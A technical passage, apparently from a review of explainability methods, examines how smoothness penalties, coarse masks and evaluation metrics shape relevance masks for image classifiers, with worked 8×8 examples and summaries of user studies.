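Alzantot and colleagues assume that neighbouring pixels should have similar relevance when they ask for explanations in terms of objects and their parts. They contrast their approach with LIME, an older method that divides the image into superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) and gives each patch a single relevance value. This is a very strict form of smoothness, and it depends on how well the patches match the objects. If two neighbouring objects have similar colours, one patch may include parts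 of both. In one of their photographs, LIME gives the background the same relevance as a golf ball.

A roughness penalty doesn't fix the boundaries in advance. On small photographs, the masks of Alzantot and colleagues highlight car tyres and aeroplane wings, the sort of parts they hoped for. But this is weak evidence for the assumption, because the penalty favours connected regions whether or not the classifier uses them.

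Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, estimate how much each of an image's connected areas contributes to the score. Each area is darker or brighter than some threshold, and its holes are filled in. They warn that the method may work less well when a classifier relies mainly on fine textures, which have no well-defined shapes.

The assumption also fails when relevant and irrelevant patterns occupy the same part of the image. Kolek and colleagues give the example of a child playing a harp. A smooth pixel mask can mark the harp's area, but can't keep the harp and remove the child. Their own method separates them by masking edges and textures instead of pixels, and they take this as a sign that the classifier can recognise the harp without the player. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks also often failed to highlight very small objects, and attributed this to the penalties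 on mask size and roughness.

Connected evidence need not be compact. By the measure used for the 8×8 masks, a 10×10 block away from the border has a roughness of 40, a straight line of 100 pixels has 202, and 100 isolated pixels have 400. The line is about five times as rough as the block, though both are connected. The blood vessels that Sunger and colleagues study are shaped more like the line, so a roughness penalty that works for a dog's face may erase a vessel. Assuming that evidence is connected justifies keeping pixels together, but not preferring round blobs.

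### Whether people understand smooth maps better

The user studies on this question vary the method, the display or the classifier, but none isolates the smoothness of a mask. The most relevant is *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), which tested how well different relevance maps help people work out a classifier's strategy. On a data set where the classifier relied on the background, plain gradient maps were the least useful. They tend to break one large relevant area into many small patches, so people can't easily tell whether the classifier uses the whole area or a complicated combination of details.

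On a data set of leaves, where the classifier used very fine features, the same gradient maps were the most useful. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad brought no improvement. Maps from Grad-CAM, which works from a coarse late layer of the network, were too blurred to pick out those features, as were maps made by covering the image one patch at a time. The paper's hypothesis is that different methods suit features of different sizes. If that is right, the best degree of smoothness depends on the classifier readers are trying to understand.

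Prabhakaran and colleagues ran a study with 43 participants and 976 trials, using 150 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. In one task, participants guessed the class of a photograph after seeing only the parts that a method had marked. In the other, they chose the most interpretable of several explanations.

| Method | Class guessed correctly | Chosen as most interpretable |
|---|---|---|
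| Grad-CAM (coarse, smooth map) | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP (connected shapes) | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| SHAP-BPT (hierarchy of regions) | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP (hierarchy of regions) | 81.6% | not reported |

Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP differ by only 2 percentage points on the guessing task, which is too little to rank them. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points even if all 976 trials had been guessing trials, divided equally among the four methods. The preference for connected shapes over Grad-CAM's smooth map is much clearer, and suggests that people like grouped pixels with definite outlines, which is different from liking gradual changes. But the methods differ in more than smoothness, and guessing the class correctly shows that a person can recognise the object, not that they have learned how the classifier recognises it.

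Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how people judge relevance maps displayed in different ways. They divided 90 participants into three equal groups, who saw the maps as binary masks, contour lines or heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one map under nine display settings and picked those that captured the object faithfully. Participants judged maps more favourably when most values were close to either 0 or 1. They were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. This would favour heavily smoothed masks, which tend to spill over the edge of an object, but the study didn't test this. All its maps came from Grad-CAM and were already fairly smooth.

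Some evidence suggests that smoothing makes a map look more human without adding information about the model. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the attention maps of AI models with records of where people looked in the same images, scoring each match as a percentage of the level set by human viewers. Blurring the maps, which left the models themselves unchanged, raised every model's score by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points and did not alter their ranking. A smoothed map may look more convincing because it resembles a person's gaze.

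User ratings have a similar weakness. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students how far they trusted and understood maps from differently trained classifiers. Their ratings measure satisfaction with the maps, and the maps differed in the classifier used as well as in smoothness.

Readability is thus a weak reason for putting smoothness into the optimisation, because a researcher can blur a copy of a speckled map for display and keep the original for testing. But blurring a mask afterwards can't make it valid. Blurring the espresso mask would give a tidy highlight along the rim of the cup, but the highlight would still come from the swirls.

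### Whether smoothness hides scattered evidence

A roughness penalty comes from the person who wants the explanation, not from the classifier. If a classifier relies on scattered pixels, a smooth mask may hide this. For example, suppose two classifiers score the 8×8 image. The first gives a score of 1 when all four pixels of a certain 2×2 block are fully visible, and 0 otherwise. The second does the same for four pixels that are far apart. All of these pixels are away from the border, and the size weight λ is 0.05.

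The correct mask has the value 1 − 4 × 0.05 − 8β for the first classifier and 1 − 4 × 0.05 − 16β for the second. An empty mask has the value 0, so the correct mask has the higher value if β is below 0.1 for the block, but only if β is below 0.05 for the scattered pixels. At β = 0.07, the method returns the correct mask for the first classifier and an empty mask for the second, even though the two correct masks are equally accurate and equally small.

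A researcher who gets an empty mask at least knows that something is wrong. With a real photograph, the optimiser may instead find a connected region that supports the class moderately well, and the mask would look reasonable. The leaf experiment gives this concern some support, since its coarse maps failed to show the fine features that the classifier used. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also does not settle whether the noise in pixel-by-pixel maps reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

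Defenders of smoothness can reply that a rough mask doesn't show which pixels the classifier used either. A scattered mask may preserve the class because the classifier used those pixels in the original photograph, or because the mask arranged them into a new pattern, as with the barn. The score is high in both cases. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artifacts reveal how a network responds to strange patterns. But the network would almost never encounter such images, and its response to them doesn't explain its decision on the photograph.

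The reply is correct that a rough mask is not enough to show that a classifier uses scattered pixels. But a smooth mask doesn't show that it uses a connected region either, because the smoothness penalty would have favoured one anyway.

Further tests can help distinguish the two cases, though the existing ones tend to favour smooth masks. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks further, converted them to yes-or-no masks at 20 thresholds, and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with constant, noise and blur replacements. The scores fell quickly with all three, which is good evidence that the masks did not depend on a delicate pattern or a particular replacement. But the extra blurring would also destroy a mask that correctly marked scattered pixels. Shifting the image slightly against the mask has the same drawback, because a mask value meant for one pixel then lands on its neighbour.

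A fairer test would convert the rough mask to yes-or-no values without blurring it, then vary what replaces the hidden pixels. The conversion removes the faint shading that fooled the classifier in the tabby-cat example. Pixels that are sufficient on their own should preserve the class whether the replacement is grey, noise or blur, whereas a pattern tuned to one shade of grey probably wouldn't. Passing this test would not be conclusive, though, because the barn appeared even with constantly changing noise.

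A more informative test would be to train a classifier on images whose label depends only on a few scattered pixels, so that the correct mask is known. If a method at its usual smoothness setting returns a connected region or an empty mask for this classifier, its smooth masks for other classifiers are not evidence that those classifiers use connected regions.

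## How smoothness is written into a mask

A method can encourage smoothness by penalizing rough masks in its objective, or enforce it by building masks from pieces too large to form fine patterns. Many methods do both. The choice determines how sharp a mask's borders can be and how well the method prevents faint patterns that change the score without removing evidence.

### Differences between neighbours

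The best-known penalty, total variation, comes from image denoising. In 1992, Rudin, Osher and Fatemi proposed cleaning a noisy image by finding a similar image with a smaller total variation. Noise consists of many small ups and downs, which all add to the total, while an edge adds its height only once. The method can therefore remove much of the noise and keep the edges, which ordinary averaging would blur. For a relevance mask, the class score replaces the requirement to stay close to the original, because there is no noisy original to match.

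Most roughness penalties on masks have the form

roughness = Σ |m_i − m_j|^β

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels. An exponent β of 1 gives absolute total variation, the measure used for the 8×8 masks above, and an exponent of 2 gives the squared version. Fong and Vedaldi also call their penalty total variation, but their default exponent is 3. Alzantot and colleagues use second differences instead. Along a row, these are m_(j−1) − 2m_j + m_(j+1), which measures how much the slope changes at pixel j.

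Suppose the mask values along a row rise from 0 to 1, either in one step or in ten equal steps of 0.1.

| Penalty | One step | Ten equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences | 1 | 1 |
| Squared differences | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cubed differences | 1 | 0.01 |
| Absolute second differences | 2 | 0.2 |

Absolute total variation depends only on how much the mask value rises across a border, so it favours neither sharp nor gradual borders. The other smoothness penalties favour gradual borders, which leave the reader to guess where the evidence ends. The size penalty doesn't counteract this preference, because a ramp centred on the original border has the same sum of mask values, so only the score term can keep the border sharp.

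If all mask values are 0 or 1, the exponent makes no difference, since 0 and 1 stay the same when squared or cubed, and the 2×2 block is still half as rough as the four isolated pixels. The exponent matters for fractional values, and therefore for faint artifacts. In the earlier 224×224 example, a mask lowered the score by changing a random half of the pixels by 0.04. About 50,000 neighbouring pairs then differ by 0.04, which adds up to about 2,000 in absolute differences, 80 in squared differences and 3 in cubed differences. For a mask that deletes a square object covering a tenth of the image, the total is about 280 with any of these exponents if the border is sharp. If the border fades over ten pixels, the total is still about 280 in absolute differences, but only 28 in squared differences and 3 in cubed differences. The artifact is thus about seven times as rough as the deletion with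 the faded border under the absolute penalty, about three times as rough under the squared one, and hardly rougher under the cubed one. A high exponent therefore gives little protection against faint patterns unless something else rules them out.

A lower exponent should also give sharper masks. In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi reduced it from 3 to 2 to get "sharper, less coarsely smoothed masks". But they also made the weight on mask size ten times larger, so the sharper masks may not be due to the exponent alone.

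If absolute total variation adds up horizontal and vertical differences separately, it penalizes a diagonal border about 1.4 times as much as a horizontal border of the same length, because the diagonal is made of small steps. The original denoising method avoids most of this bias by taking the square root of the sum of the two squared differences at each pixel.

Text explanations have a one-dimensional version of the same penalty. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trains a network to select the words that justify a prediction about a text. With z_t equal to 1 if word t is selected and 0 otherwise, the penalty is λ₁·Σ z_t + λ₂·Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|. The first sum counts the selected words, and the second counts the breaks between selected and unselected words. The penalty is 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ for four consecutive words in the middle of a text and 4λ₁ + 8λ₂ for four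 separate words. A phrase has two breaks however long it is, but a larger region of an image has a longer border, so the penalty for a 4×4 block of ones is 16, twice that for a 2×2 block.

### Penalties applied before the final mask

Some methods smooth the numbers from which they compute the mask instead of the mask itself. NeuroMask, the method of Alzantot and colleagues, gives each pixel an unrestricted weight W and turns it into a mask value with the sigmoid function, m = σ(W). Its smoothness penalty is

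Σ |∂²W/∂x² + ∂²W/∂y²|

This is the absolute Laplacian, the sum of the second differences in the horizontal and vertical directions. Applied directly to the 8×8 masks, it would give a penalty of 16 for the 2×2 block and 32 for the four isolated pixels, the same ratio as under total variation.

The Laplacian penalty applies to the weights before the sigmoid, so a gradual change in the weights can still produce a fairly sharp border in the mask. Suppose the weights rise from −20 to 20 in ten steps of 4. The mask values stay close to 0 at first, go from 0.02 to 0.5 to 0.98 in two steps, and then stay close to 1. The penalty is 8 for this ramp and 80 for a single jump from −20 to 20, so it strongly favours gradual changes in the weights.

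One drawback of this approach is that the penalty no longer corresponds to visible roughness. Weights of 5 and 20 give mask values of 0.993 and almost exactly 1, which look the same, yet the penalty on the difference is large. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at such extreme weights, so the class score has almost no influence on them. NeuroMask draws its starting weights at random between −20 and 20, which puts three quarters of the initial mask values within 0.007 of 0 or 1, so the penalty has to smooth a mask that starts as near-binary noise.

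The Laplacian penalty also misses some variation. It is zero on a steady slope, except where the slope begins and ends. It also adds the horizontal and vertical terms before taking the absolute value, so an upward curve in one direction can cancel a downward curve in the other. The penalty is therefore zero for a saddle-shaped set of weights, such as W = x² − y², away from the image border.

Li and Ji penalise differences between the random gates that determine whether each pixel stays visible. They compare each gate with four of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, so pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected. Ideally, the penalty would be the average of |z_i − z_j| over random draws of the gates z. In practice, they summarise each gate by a single number y and penalise |y_i − y_j|.

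The two calculations agree when the gates are settled at 0 or 1, but not when they vary between draws. If two independent gates are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, they differ in half of all draws, so their average difference is 0.5. The difference between their summary numbers is 0. A mask full of such gates therefore incurs no smoothness penalty, although any single draw from it looks like static. The final mask has no randomness and so no static, but the static does affect the classifier's input during training.

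Li and Ji describe y as the expected value of the gate, but their formula gives the probability that the gate is not zero, which is about 0.83 for a gate whose expected value is 0.5. This lowers the penalty for sharp borders. A pixel just inside the range where the final mask is 1 has a y of about 0.96, and one just inside the range where it is 0 has a y of about 0.5. The penalty for the border between them is 0.46, less than half of what it would be under absolute total variation.

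### Coarse masks and blurring

A coarse mask has far fewer values than the image has pixels. On a 224×224 image, a 28×28 mask has 784 values, each covering 8×8 pixels, while a 7×7 mask has 49 values, each covering 32×32 pixels. The program enlarges the mask to the image's size before using it to edit the image. With bilinear enlargement, each pixel gets a weighted average of the nearest mask values, so a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring values becomes a ramp about 8 pixels wide for the 28×28 mask and 32 pixels wide for the 7×7 mask. The enlarged mask cannot have a sharper border or a finer pattern than this, whatever its values are.

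Fong and Vedaldi blur their enlarged 28×28 mask with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 5 pixels. After this blur, a sharp border rises from 0.16 to 0.84 over about 10 pixels. Because the blur is part of the optimisation, the classifier receives only the smoothed mask, and detail that the filter removes can't improve the objective. However, the blur also keeps small regions from reaching high values. A single cell with the value 1 among zeros peaks at only about 0.3, which is why Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi later replaced the averaging with a smooth maximum.

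Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, measured how much a penalty helps when the mask is already coarse. Their method, I-GOS, optimises a deletion mask using the gradient of the score averaged over typically 20 points between the current masked image and the full replacement. They tested it on ImageNet photographs with VGG19, then removed one component of the method at a time. In the results below, the deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed in order of relevance (lower is better). The insertion score is the average as pixels are restored to a blurred image in the same order (higher is better).

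| Version | Deletion, 224×224 | Insertion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| Without total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| Without added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Without the total variation penalty, the masks were slightly better at destroying the classification but much worse at marking pixels that could restore it, as one would expect from artifacts. The insertion score dropped about three times as much for the fine mask as for the coarse one, so the coarse grid already provides some of the smoothness that the penalty adds.

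However, Qi and colleagues note that the insertion score tends to be higher for coarse masks, because each step restores a larger piece of the image with more of its context. Grouping the marked pixels may raise the score in a similar way, even if it doesn't identify the evidence any better.

On the 28×28 mask, making the penalty weights on size and total variation a hundred times larger raised the insertion score of I-GOS from 0.542 to 0.570, but lowered that of Fong and Vedaldi's method from 0.534 to 0.521. The best amount of smoothing therefore depends on the optimisation method as well as on the classifier and the image.

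The weights also need to change with the resolution of the mask. When Fong and Vedaldi applied masks to the internal layers of the network VGG-16 instead of the image, they used a size weight of 0.00005 for a 112×112 mask and 0.01 for a 7×7 mask. This 200-fold increase mostly compensates for the coarse mask having 256 times fewer values to add up. They lowered the smoothness weight from 0.01 to 0.001, and the coarse mask's large cells leave little roughness to penalise. A sharp border around the same area also crosses about 16 times fewer cells in the coarse mask, so its total smoothness penalty is about 160 times lower.

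Coarse masks can hide small pieces of evidence. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to recognise COVID-19. A coarse Grad-CAM map highlighted only the chest in general. A high-resolution mask showed that the network sometimes relied on a character printed on the image, and further tests confirmed that the character alone could be enough for a COVID-19 classification. Removing the printed characters from the data made the classifiers generalise significantly better.

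Cells of 8×8 pixels remained in use after 2017. An example command in *IGOS pp*, a code repository that includes a 2023 extension to object detectors by Jiang, Khorram and Li, sets a mask size of 100 for an input size of 800, so each mask cell covers 8×8 pixels.

### Following the edges of the image

The high-resolution X-ray mask came from *iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2020), a successor to I-GOS that optimises deletion and preservation together. It also changes the roughness penalty so that it depends on the image. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives the formula as

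Σ exp(−(∇I)²/σ²) · |∇m|^β

where ∇I is the difference in the image between neighbouring pixels and ∇m is the difference in the mask. The first factor is 1 where the image is uniform and approaches 0 at a strong edge. A mask can therefore change abruptly at the outline of an object, but pays the full price for changing in the middle of an evenly coloured surface.

The parameter σ sets how large a brightness difference must be to count as an edge. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, a difference of 0.05 leaves 78% of the penalty, a difference of 0.1 leaves 37%, and a difference of 0.3 leaves about 0.01%. *iGOS++* uses a σ of 0.01 with squared mask differences. On the same brightness scale, a difference of three grey levels out of 255 would remove three quarters of the penalty. Differences of this size occur all over fur, grass and gravel, so the penalty would have little effect there.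 It would still apply in a clear sky, where the maypole mask had its artifacts.

The evidence that the new penalty is better than ordinary total variation is limited. Removing it from iGOS++ improved deletion scores and worsened insertion scores, as in I-GOS, but this only compares the penalty with no penalty. The comparison with ordinary total variation was made by eye. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that iGOS++ as a whole raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at both 28×28 and 224×224. That gain includes the effect of optimising preservation, so it doesn't show how much the new penalty contributed.

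Superpixels follow the colours of the image more rigidly, because the relevance can jump freely between patches but can't vary within one. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, explain how a common algorithm called SLIC forms the patches. It measures the distance between a pixel and the centre of a patch as

D = √((colour distance/w_c)² + (spatial distance/w_s)²)

and groups pixels with the centres they are closest to. The spatial scale w_s is the square root of the number of pixels divided by the number of patches, which is about 13 for a 224×224 image with 300 patches. With the usual w_c of 10, a colour difference of 10 counts as much as a distance of 13 pixels. Increasing w_c makes the patches more compact, and decreasing it makes them follow colour more closely.

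Alzantot and colleagues had trouble with neighbouring objects of similar colour because the colour distance in the formula is close to zero across the objects' shared border, which leaves only the spatial distance to separate them. The edge-aware penalty has a milder version of the same weakness. It is high for a mask border between the two objects, but the mask can still have one there if the score improves enough.

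Hartley and colleagues add that even patches that fit the objects perfectly may not fit the features the classifier uses, and may split one important feature between two patches. XRAI, another superpixel method, widens every patch by 5 pixels to include more of the edges, which would roughly triple the area of a square patch 13 pixels wide. Hartley and colleagues instead add a third term to the distance, based on a gradient map of the class score, or use this term in place of colour. Two objects of the same colour can then end up in different patches if their gradients differ. But any errors in the gradient map also affect the patches, which are scored with the same map.

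No single patch size is likely to suit every classifier. In deletion tests by Hartley and colleagues, versions of SWAG did better than the other region-based methods on every combination of data set and network except a set of dog photographs classified by ResNet50, where LIME did better. They suggest that LIME's patches matched whole heads, while SWAG's tended to focus on eyes and mouths.

### Shifting the image

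Random shifts make artifacts less effective without comparing neighbouring mask values at all. At each optimisation step, Fong and Vedaldi move the image by a small random distance τ and leave the mask where it is. In a deletion test, the program then minimises the average score

E_τ[f_c(image shifted by τ, edited with mask m)]

plus the usual penalties. With their default of 0 to 3 pixels in each direction, every mask value acts on 16 different image pixels over the course of the optimisation. A value that lowers the score only when it falls on one particular pixel loses most of its effect.

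The earlier faint-pattern example shows roughly how much shifting helps. Without shifts, the mask lowered the log-odds of the class by about 5. If the effects of individual pixels move with the image, each mask value has the average effect of 16 pixels, and these effects mostly cancel. The best faint mask then lowers the log-odds by only about 1, so a class probability of 99% falls to about 97% instead of 40%. The 8×8 blocks limited the drop further, to about 0.5, but shifting leaves the mask's resolution unchanged.

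I-GOS adds different random noise to the image at each point where it computes the gradient, for a similar reason. The noise greatly improved the insertion score of the 224×224 mask but hardly changed the score of the 28×28 mask, whose cells were already too large to represent most fine patterns.

Shifting the image offers no protection in uniform areas. A clear sky looks the same after moving three pixels, so stripes that a mask creates there also look the same after every shift. A classifier that reacts to the stripes will keep reacting to them, and the program will have no pressure to remove them unless a penalty or a coarse grid rules them out.

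## How the two properties are measured

Each method optimizes an objective with its own penalties and weights, so objective values are a poor way to compare masks from different methods. Researchers instead score finished masks with separate formulas. Some need only the mask, while others require running the classifier again on edited images.

### Concentration scores

A concentration score measures how unevenly a mask spreads its relevance over the pixels. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision systems for vehicles, and *H-Sets* (2026) both use the Gini index, which economists know as a measure of income inequality. With the d mask values sorted from the smallest, v_1, to the largest, v_d, it is

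G = 1 − 2·Σ (v_k/‖v‖₁)·(d − k + 0.5)/d

In mask A from the 8×8 example, the four pixels with value 1 come last in the order, and each is a quarter of the total. Their factors d − k + 0.5 are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 8, so G = 1 − 2 × ¼ × 8/64 = 0.9375. For any yes-or-no mask, G is 1 minus the fraction of the image that is marked.

The exponential of the mask's entropy, exp(−Σ p_i·ln p_i), is roughly the number of pixels that share the relevance. Here p_i is the mask value at pixel i divided by the sum of all mask values. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) proposes a simpler score, the maximum mask value divided by the mean.

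| Mask | Gini index | Exponential of the entropy | Maximum ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one 2×2 block | 0.9375 | 4 | 16 |
| B: four isolated ones | 0.9375 | 4 | 16 |
| C: 0.0625 everywhere | 0 | 64 | 1 |

All three scores distinguish the uniform mask from the block and the scattered pixels, but they can't tell those two apart, because rearranging a mask's values doesn't change its scores. The scores also don't involve the classifier, so a 2×2 block in an empty corner of the sky scores as well as one on the evidence.

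The scores can also disagree. Suppose one pixel has the value 1 and the other 63 share a total of 3 equally. The Gini index is only 0.23 and the exponential of the entropy is 39, but the maximum divided by the mean is 16, as for mask A, because it depends too much on a single pixel.

Gomez and colleagues also rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This makes sense for gradient maps, whose values have no fixed range, but it can give misleading scores for masks. Rescaling turns a mask with 0.9 at four pixels and 0.8 everywhere else into mask A, which raises its score from 1.1 to 16. Mask C can't be rescaled because its highest and lowest values are the same.

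Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, instead measure complexity, using the entropy of the map's grey levels and the size of the compressed image file. Unlike the entropy above, theirs measures how varied the grey levels are, so mask C, which has a single grey level, gets the best possible value of 0. File size, unlike this entropy, depends on where the values are, because compression stores long runs of equal pixels in little space. But it combines concentration and smoothness in one number, and a uniform mask also does well on it.

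### Insertion, deletion and region perturbation

To check whether the marked pixels matter to the classifier, one can remove them and watch the class score. Samek and colleagues rank the regions of an image by relevance, replace the most relevant region with random values, then the next, and so on. They summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1))·Σ [f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)], for k = 0 to L

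where x⁰ is the original image and xᵏ is the image after k replacements. If the score goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the AOPC is 0.425. If another ranking takes it from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the AOPC is 0.275. Both rankings end at the same score, but the first found the important regions sooner. Samek and colleagues used regions of 9×9 pixels and replaced 100 of them, or 15.7% of the image, in 5,040 photographs from each of three data sets.

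Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores in 2018, and Qi and colleagues used them to test I-GOS. Each score is the area under a curve that plots the class score as pixels are removed or restored in order of relevance.

These curves depend only on how the mask ranks the pixels. The mask with values of 0.9 and 0.8 ranks them as mask A does, so it gets the same curves. Gomez and colleagues show four versions of one relevance map, from diffuse to sharply focused, that have identical insertion and deletion scores. The curves therefore can't show whether a mask gives low values to the irrelevant pixels, which is one of the two things discrimination requires.

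A yes-or-no mask barely ranks the pixels. Mask A has four pixels tied for first place and 60 tied for last, so the curve depends on how the program breaks the ties. Kolek and colleagues therefore consider such metrics a poor fit for masks. A mask already specifies one edited image, so they prefer to run the classifier on that image.

Other tests use the relevance values themselves. Gomez and colleagues remove areas in order of relevance and compute the correlation between each area's relevance and the drop in the score when it is removed. For six kinds of map of the same ResNet50 on bird photographs, this correlation was between 0.31 and 0.57. When they restored areas instead, it was between −0.12 and −0.04, so the values gave almost no indication of the size of the effect. They add that these methods were not designed for that purpose.

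Infidelity, a score that Yeh and colleagues proposed, also uses the values. As Sarpong and Commey define it, one subtracts a random perturbation I from the image and compares the actual drop in the score with the drop that the map φ predicts:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

If the map predicts a drop of 0.3 and the model's score falls by 0.5, this perturbation contributes a squared error of 0.04. Infidelity suits maps whose values are meant to add up to a prediction. A mask value of 1 marks a pixel as supporting the decision but doesn't specify how much it contributes, so a good mask can have high infidelity.

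### How removal affects the result

Removing pixels also adds edges to the image. Blanking out 81 isolated pixels creates 324 pixel sides that border original content, compared with only 36 for a 9×9 block. Removing single pixels therefore covers the image with speckle, which can lower the class score even if none of the removed pixels was evidence for the class.

Gomez and colleagues looked for signs of this by recording a ResNet50's internal representations of 100 images during deletion and insertion, along with those of 500 unedited test images, and projecting them all onto a plane. With 40% of the image blanked out, the representations were already far from those of the unedited images. Blurring also moved the representations away, though apparently less far. These distances are evidence that the classifier treats the edited images as unusual, although the projection can distort them.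 They don't show how much of the fall in the score comes from the editing.

Removing whole regions reduces the speckle but can change which map scores better. Suppose regions X and Y have four pixels each, and the class score depends on only one pixel, which is in X. A fine map gives that pixel a relevance of 1, the other pixels in X 0, and each pixel in Y 0.3. A smooth map gives each pixel in X 0.5 and each pixel in Y 0.3. If we remove single pixels in order of relevance, the important pixel goes at the first step with the fine map and at step 2.5 on average with the smooth map. If we remove regions in order of total relevance, Y goes first with the fine map, because its total is 1.2 against 1.0 for X, while X goes first with the smooth map.

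Single-pixel removal can therefore score a map higher for scattering its high values, and region removal can score it higher for spreading them out. Samek and colleagues used only one region size, so their experiment doesn't show how often the ranking of real methods depends on region size. Qi and colleagues warn that coarse masks tend to get higher insertion scores, which is consistent with the example.

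Retraining is another way to deal with the unusual images. Sarpong and Commey describe the ROAR test by Hooker and colleagues, which removes the pixels marked most relevant from all the images, trains a new classifier on the edited images, and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random removal. The new classifier is used to blanked-out areas, so a larger fall in accuracy should mean that the map marked useful pixels. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation because each removal level needs its own training run.

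Retraining also measures something somewhat different from which pixels the original classifier used. The original may have relied on a dog's ears while the new one learns to use the tail, so removing the ears reduces accuracy only slightly even though the map was right. The outline of the removed area may also reveal the class, as when a blank patch has the shape of a vase.

### The crop score

Dabkowski and Gal avoid edited pixels by cropping. They find the smallest rectangle that contains all the marked pixels, cut it out of the original photograph, and resize it to fit the classifier. If the rectangle covers a fraction a of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability p, the score is

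log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

and lower is better. For a crop that covers 20% of the image and has a class probability of 0.8, this is −1.61 + 0.22 = −1.39. For the whole photograph with a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. The minimum of 0.05 keeps tiny crops from dominating the score. Above that minimum, halving the area is worth as much as doubling the probability, so a crop of 10% with a probability of only 0.4 also scores −1.39.

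Unlike the concentration scores, the crop score can distinguish masks A and B. The crop for A is 2×2 pixels, or 6.25% of the image. If B's four ones are spread as widely as possible without touching the border, its crop is 6×6 pixels, or 56.25%. With a probability of 0.8 for both, A scores −2.55 and B scores −0.35.

But the score rewards compactness, which is not the same as smoothness. A blood vessel that runs diagonally across the retina needs a crop of almost the whole image, however well the mask follows it. The crop for B also contains 32 unmarked pixels, so a high probability doesn't show that the four marked ones are enough. The resizing ignores the crop's proportions, so it distorts a long, thin object before it reaches the classifier.

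### Retained probability and new edges

Kolek and colleagues combine the effect on the classifier and the size of the mask in a conciseness-preciseness score:

CP = retained class probability / retained image information

The numerator is the class probability after masking divided by the probability before. The denominator compares the masked image with the original, using either the l1 norm or the exponential of the entropy of the squared pixel values.

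The choice between the l1 norm and the entropy matters for faint masks. Suppose an image's pixels are all about equally bright, and a sharp mask keeping a quarter of them and a uniform mask of 0.25 both retain 90% of the class probability. Under the l1 norm, both masks retain a quarter of the information and score 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. Under the entropy, the uniform mask retains all the information, because dimming every pixel equally doesn't change each pixel's share of the total brightness. It therefore scores 0.9, while the sharp mask still scores 3.6. This makes the entropy the better test of how well a mask separates supporting pixels from the rest.

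Both versions have drawbacks. If black pixels have the value 0, a mask can be penalised very little for keeping a black cat but heavily for keeping the snow around it. The ratio can also favour a mask that loses most of the class probability. Retaining 10% of the probability with 1% of the information scores 10, while retaining 95% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9.5.

A mask that creates artifacts can also get an excellent CP score. In Kolek and colleagues' experiments, pixel masks without smoothness constraints had the best entropy-based scores, so they add a hallucination score. This is the number of edge pixels that are in the masked image but not in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. If the original has 2,000 edge pixels and masking adds 300, the score is 0.15. They find that very few of the new edges are visible when the score is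 around 0.01.

An edge count can miss a new shape with soft outlines, as well as faint changes like those in the tabby-cat photograph. Erasing edges can also create a pattern. Samek and colleagues point out that the absence of strokes on the left is part of the evidence for a handwritten 3. A mask that hides the left side of an 8 can therefore turn it into a 3, while adding only a few edge pixels where it cuts the strokes.

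Conversely, some new edges are harmless. A sharp mask border across a plain wall creates an outline against the replacement content, which counts toward the score even if it doesn't affect the classifier's output. Heavily smoothed masks avoid such outlines because they have no sharp borders. Their near-zero hallucination scores show that they add few edges, but not that they mark the right pixels.

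### Smoothness scores

Total variation is used as both a penalty and a score. Unlike the concentration scores, it distinguishes the block from the scattered pixels, but it gives the uniform mask the best value. It also grows with the length of the border, so it is a fair comparison only between masks of similar size and contrast.

The largest connected component suits long, thin evidence better. It is the number of pixels in the largest connected group of marked pixels. As a share of all marked pixels, it is 1 for A and 0.25 for B. A vessel one pixel wide also gets 1, although its total variation is about five times that of a square block with as many pixels. However, a single pixel can change the result greatly. Removing one pixel from the middle of a 100-pixel line cuts the largest component from 100 pixels to 50.

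Sunger and colleagues use a variant of this score for their eye images. They restore the pixels in order of relevance and, at each step, divide the size of the largest component by its size in the full image. Their printed rule connects neighbouring pixels whose values differ. That can work for vessels whose brightness varies from pixel to pixel, but not for a yes-or-no mask, where it leaves the 1s in a block unconnected. On the 8×8 masks, the rule gives a largest component of 3 pixels for A and at least 5 for B, which reverses the correct order.

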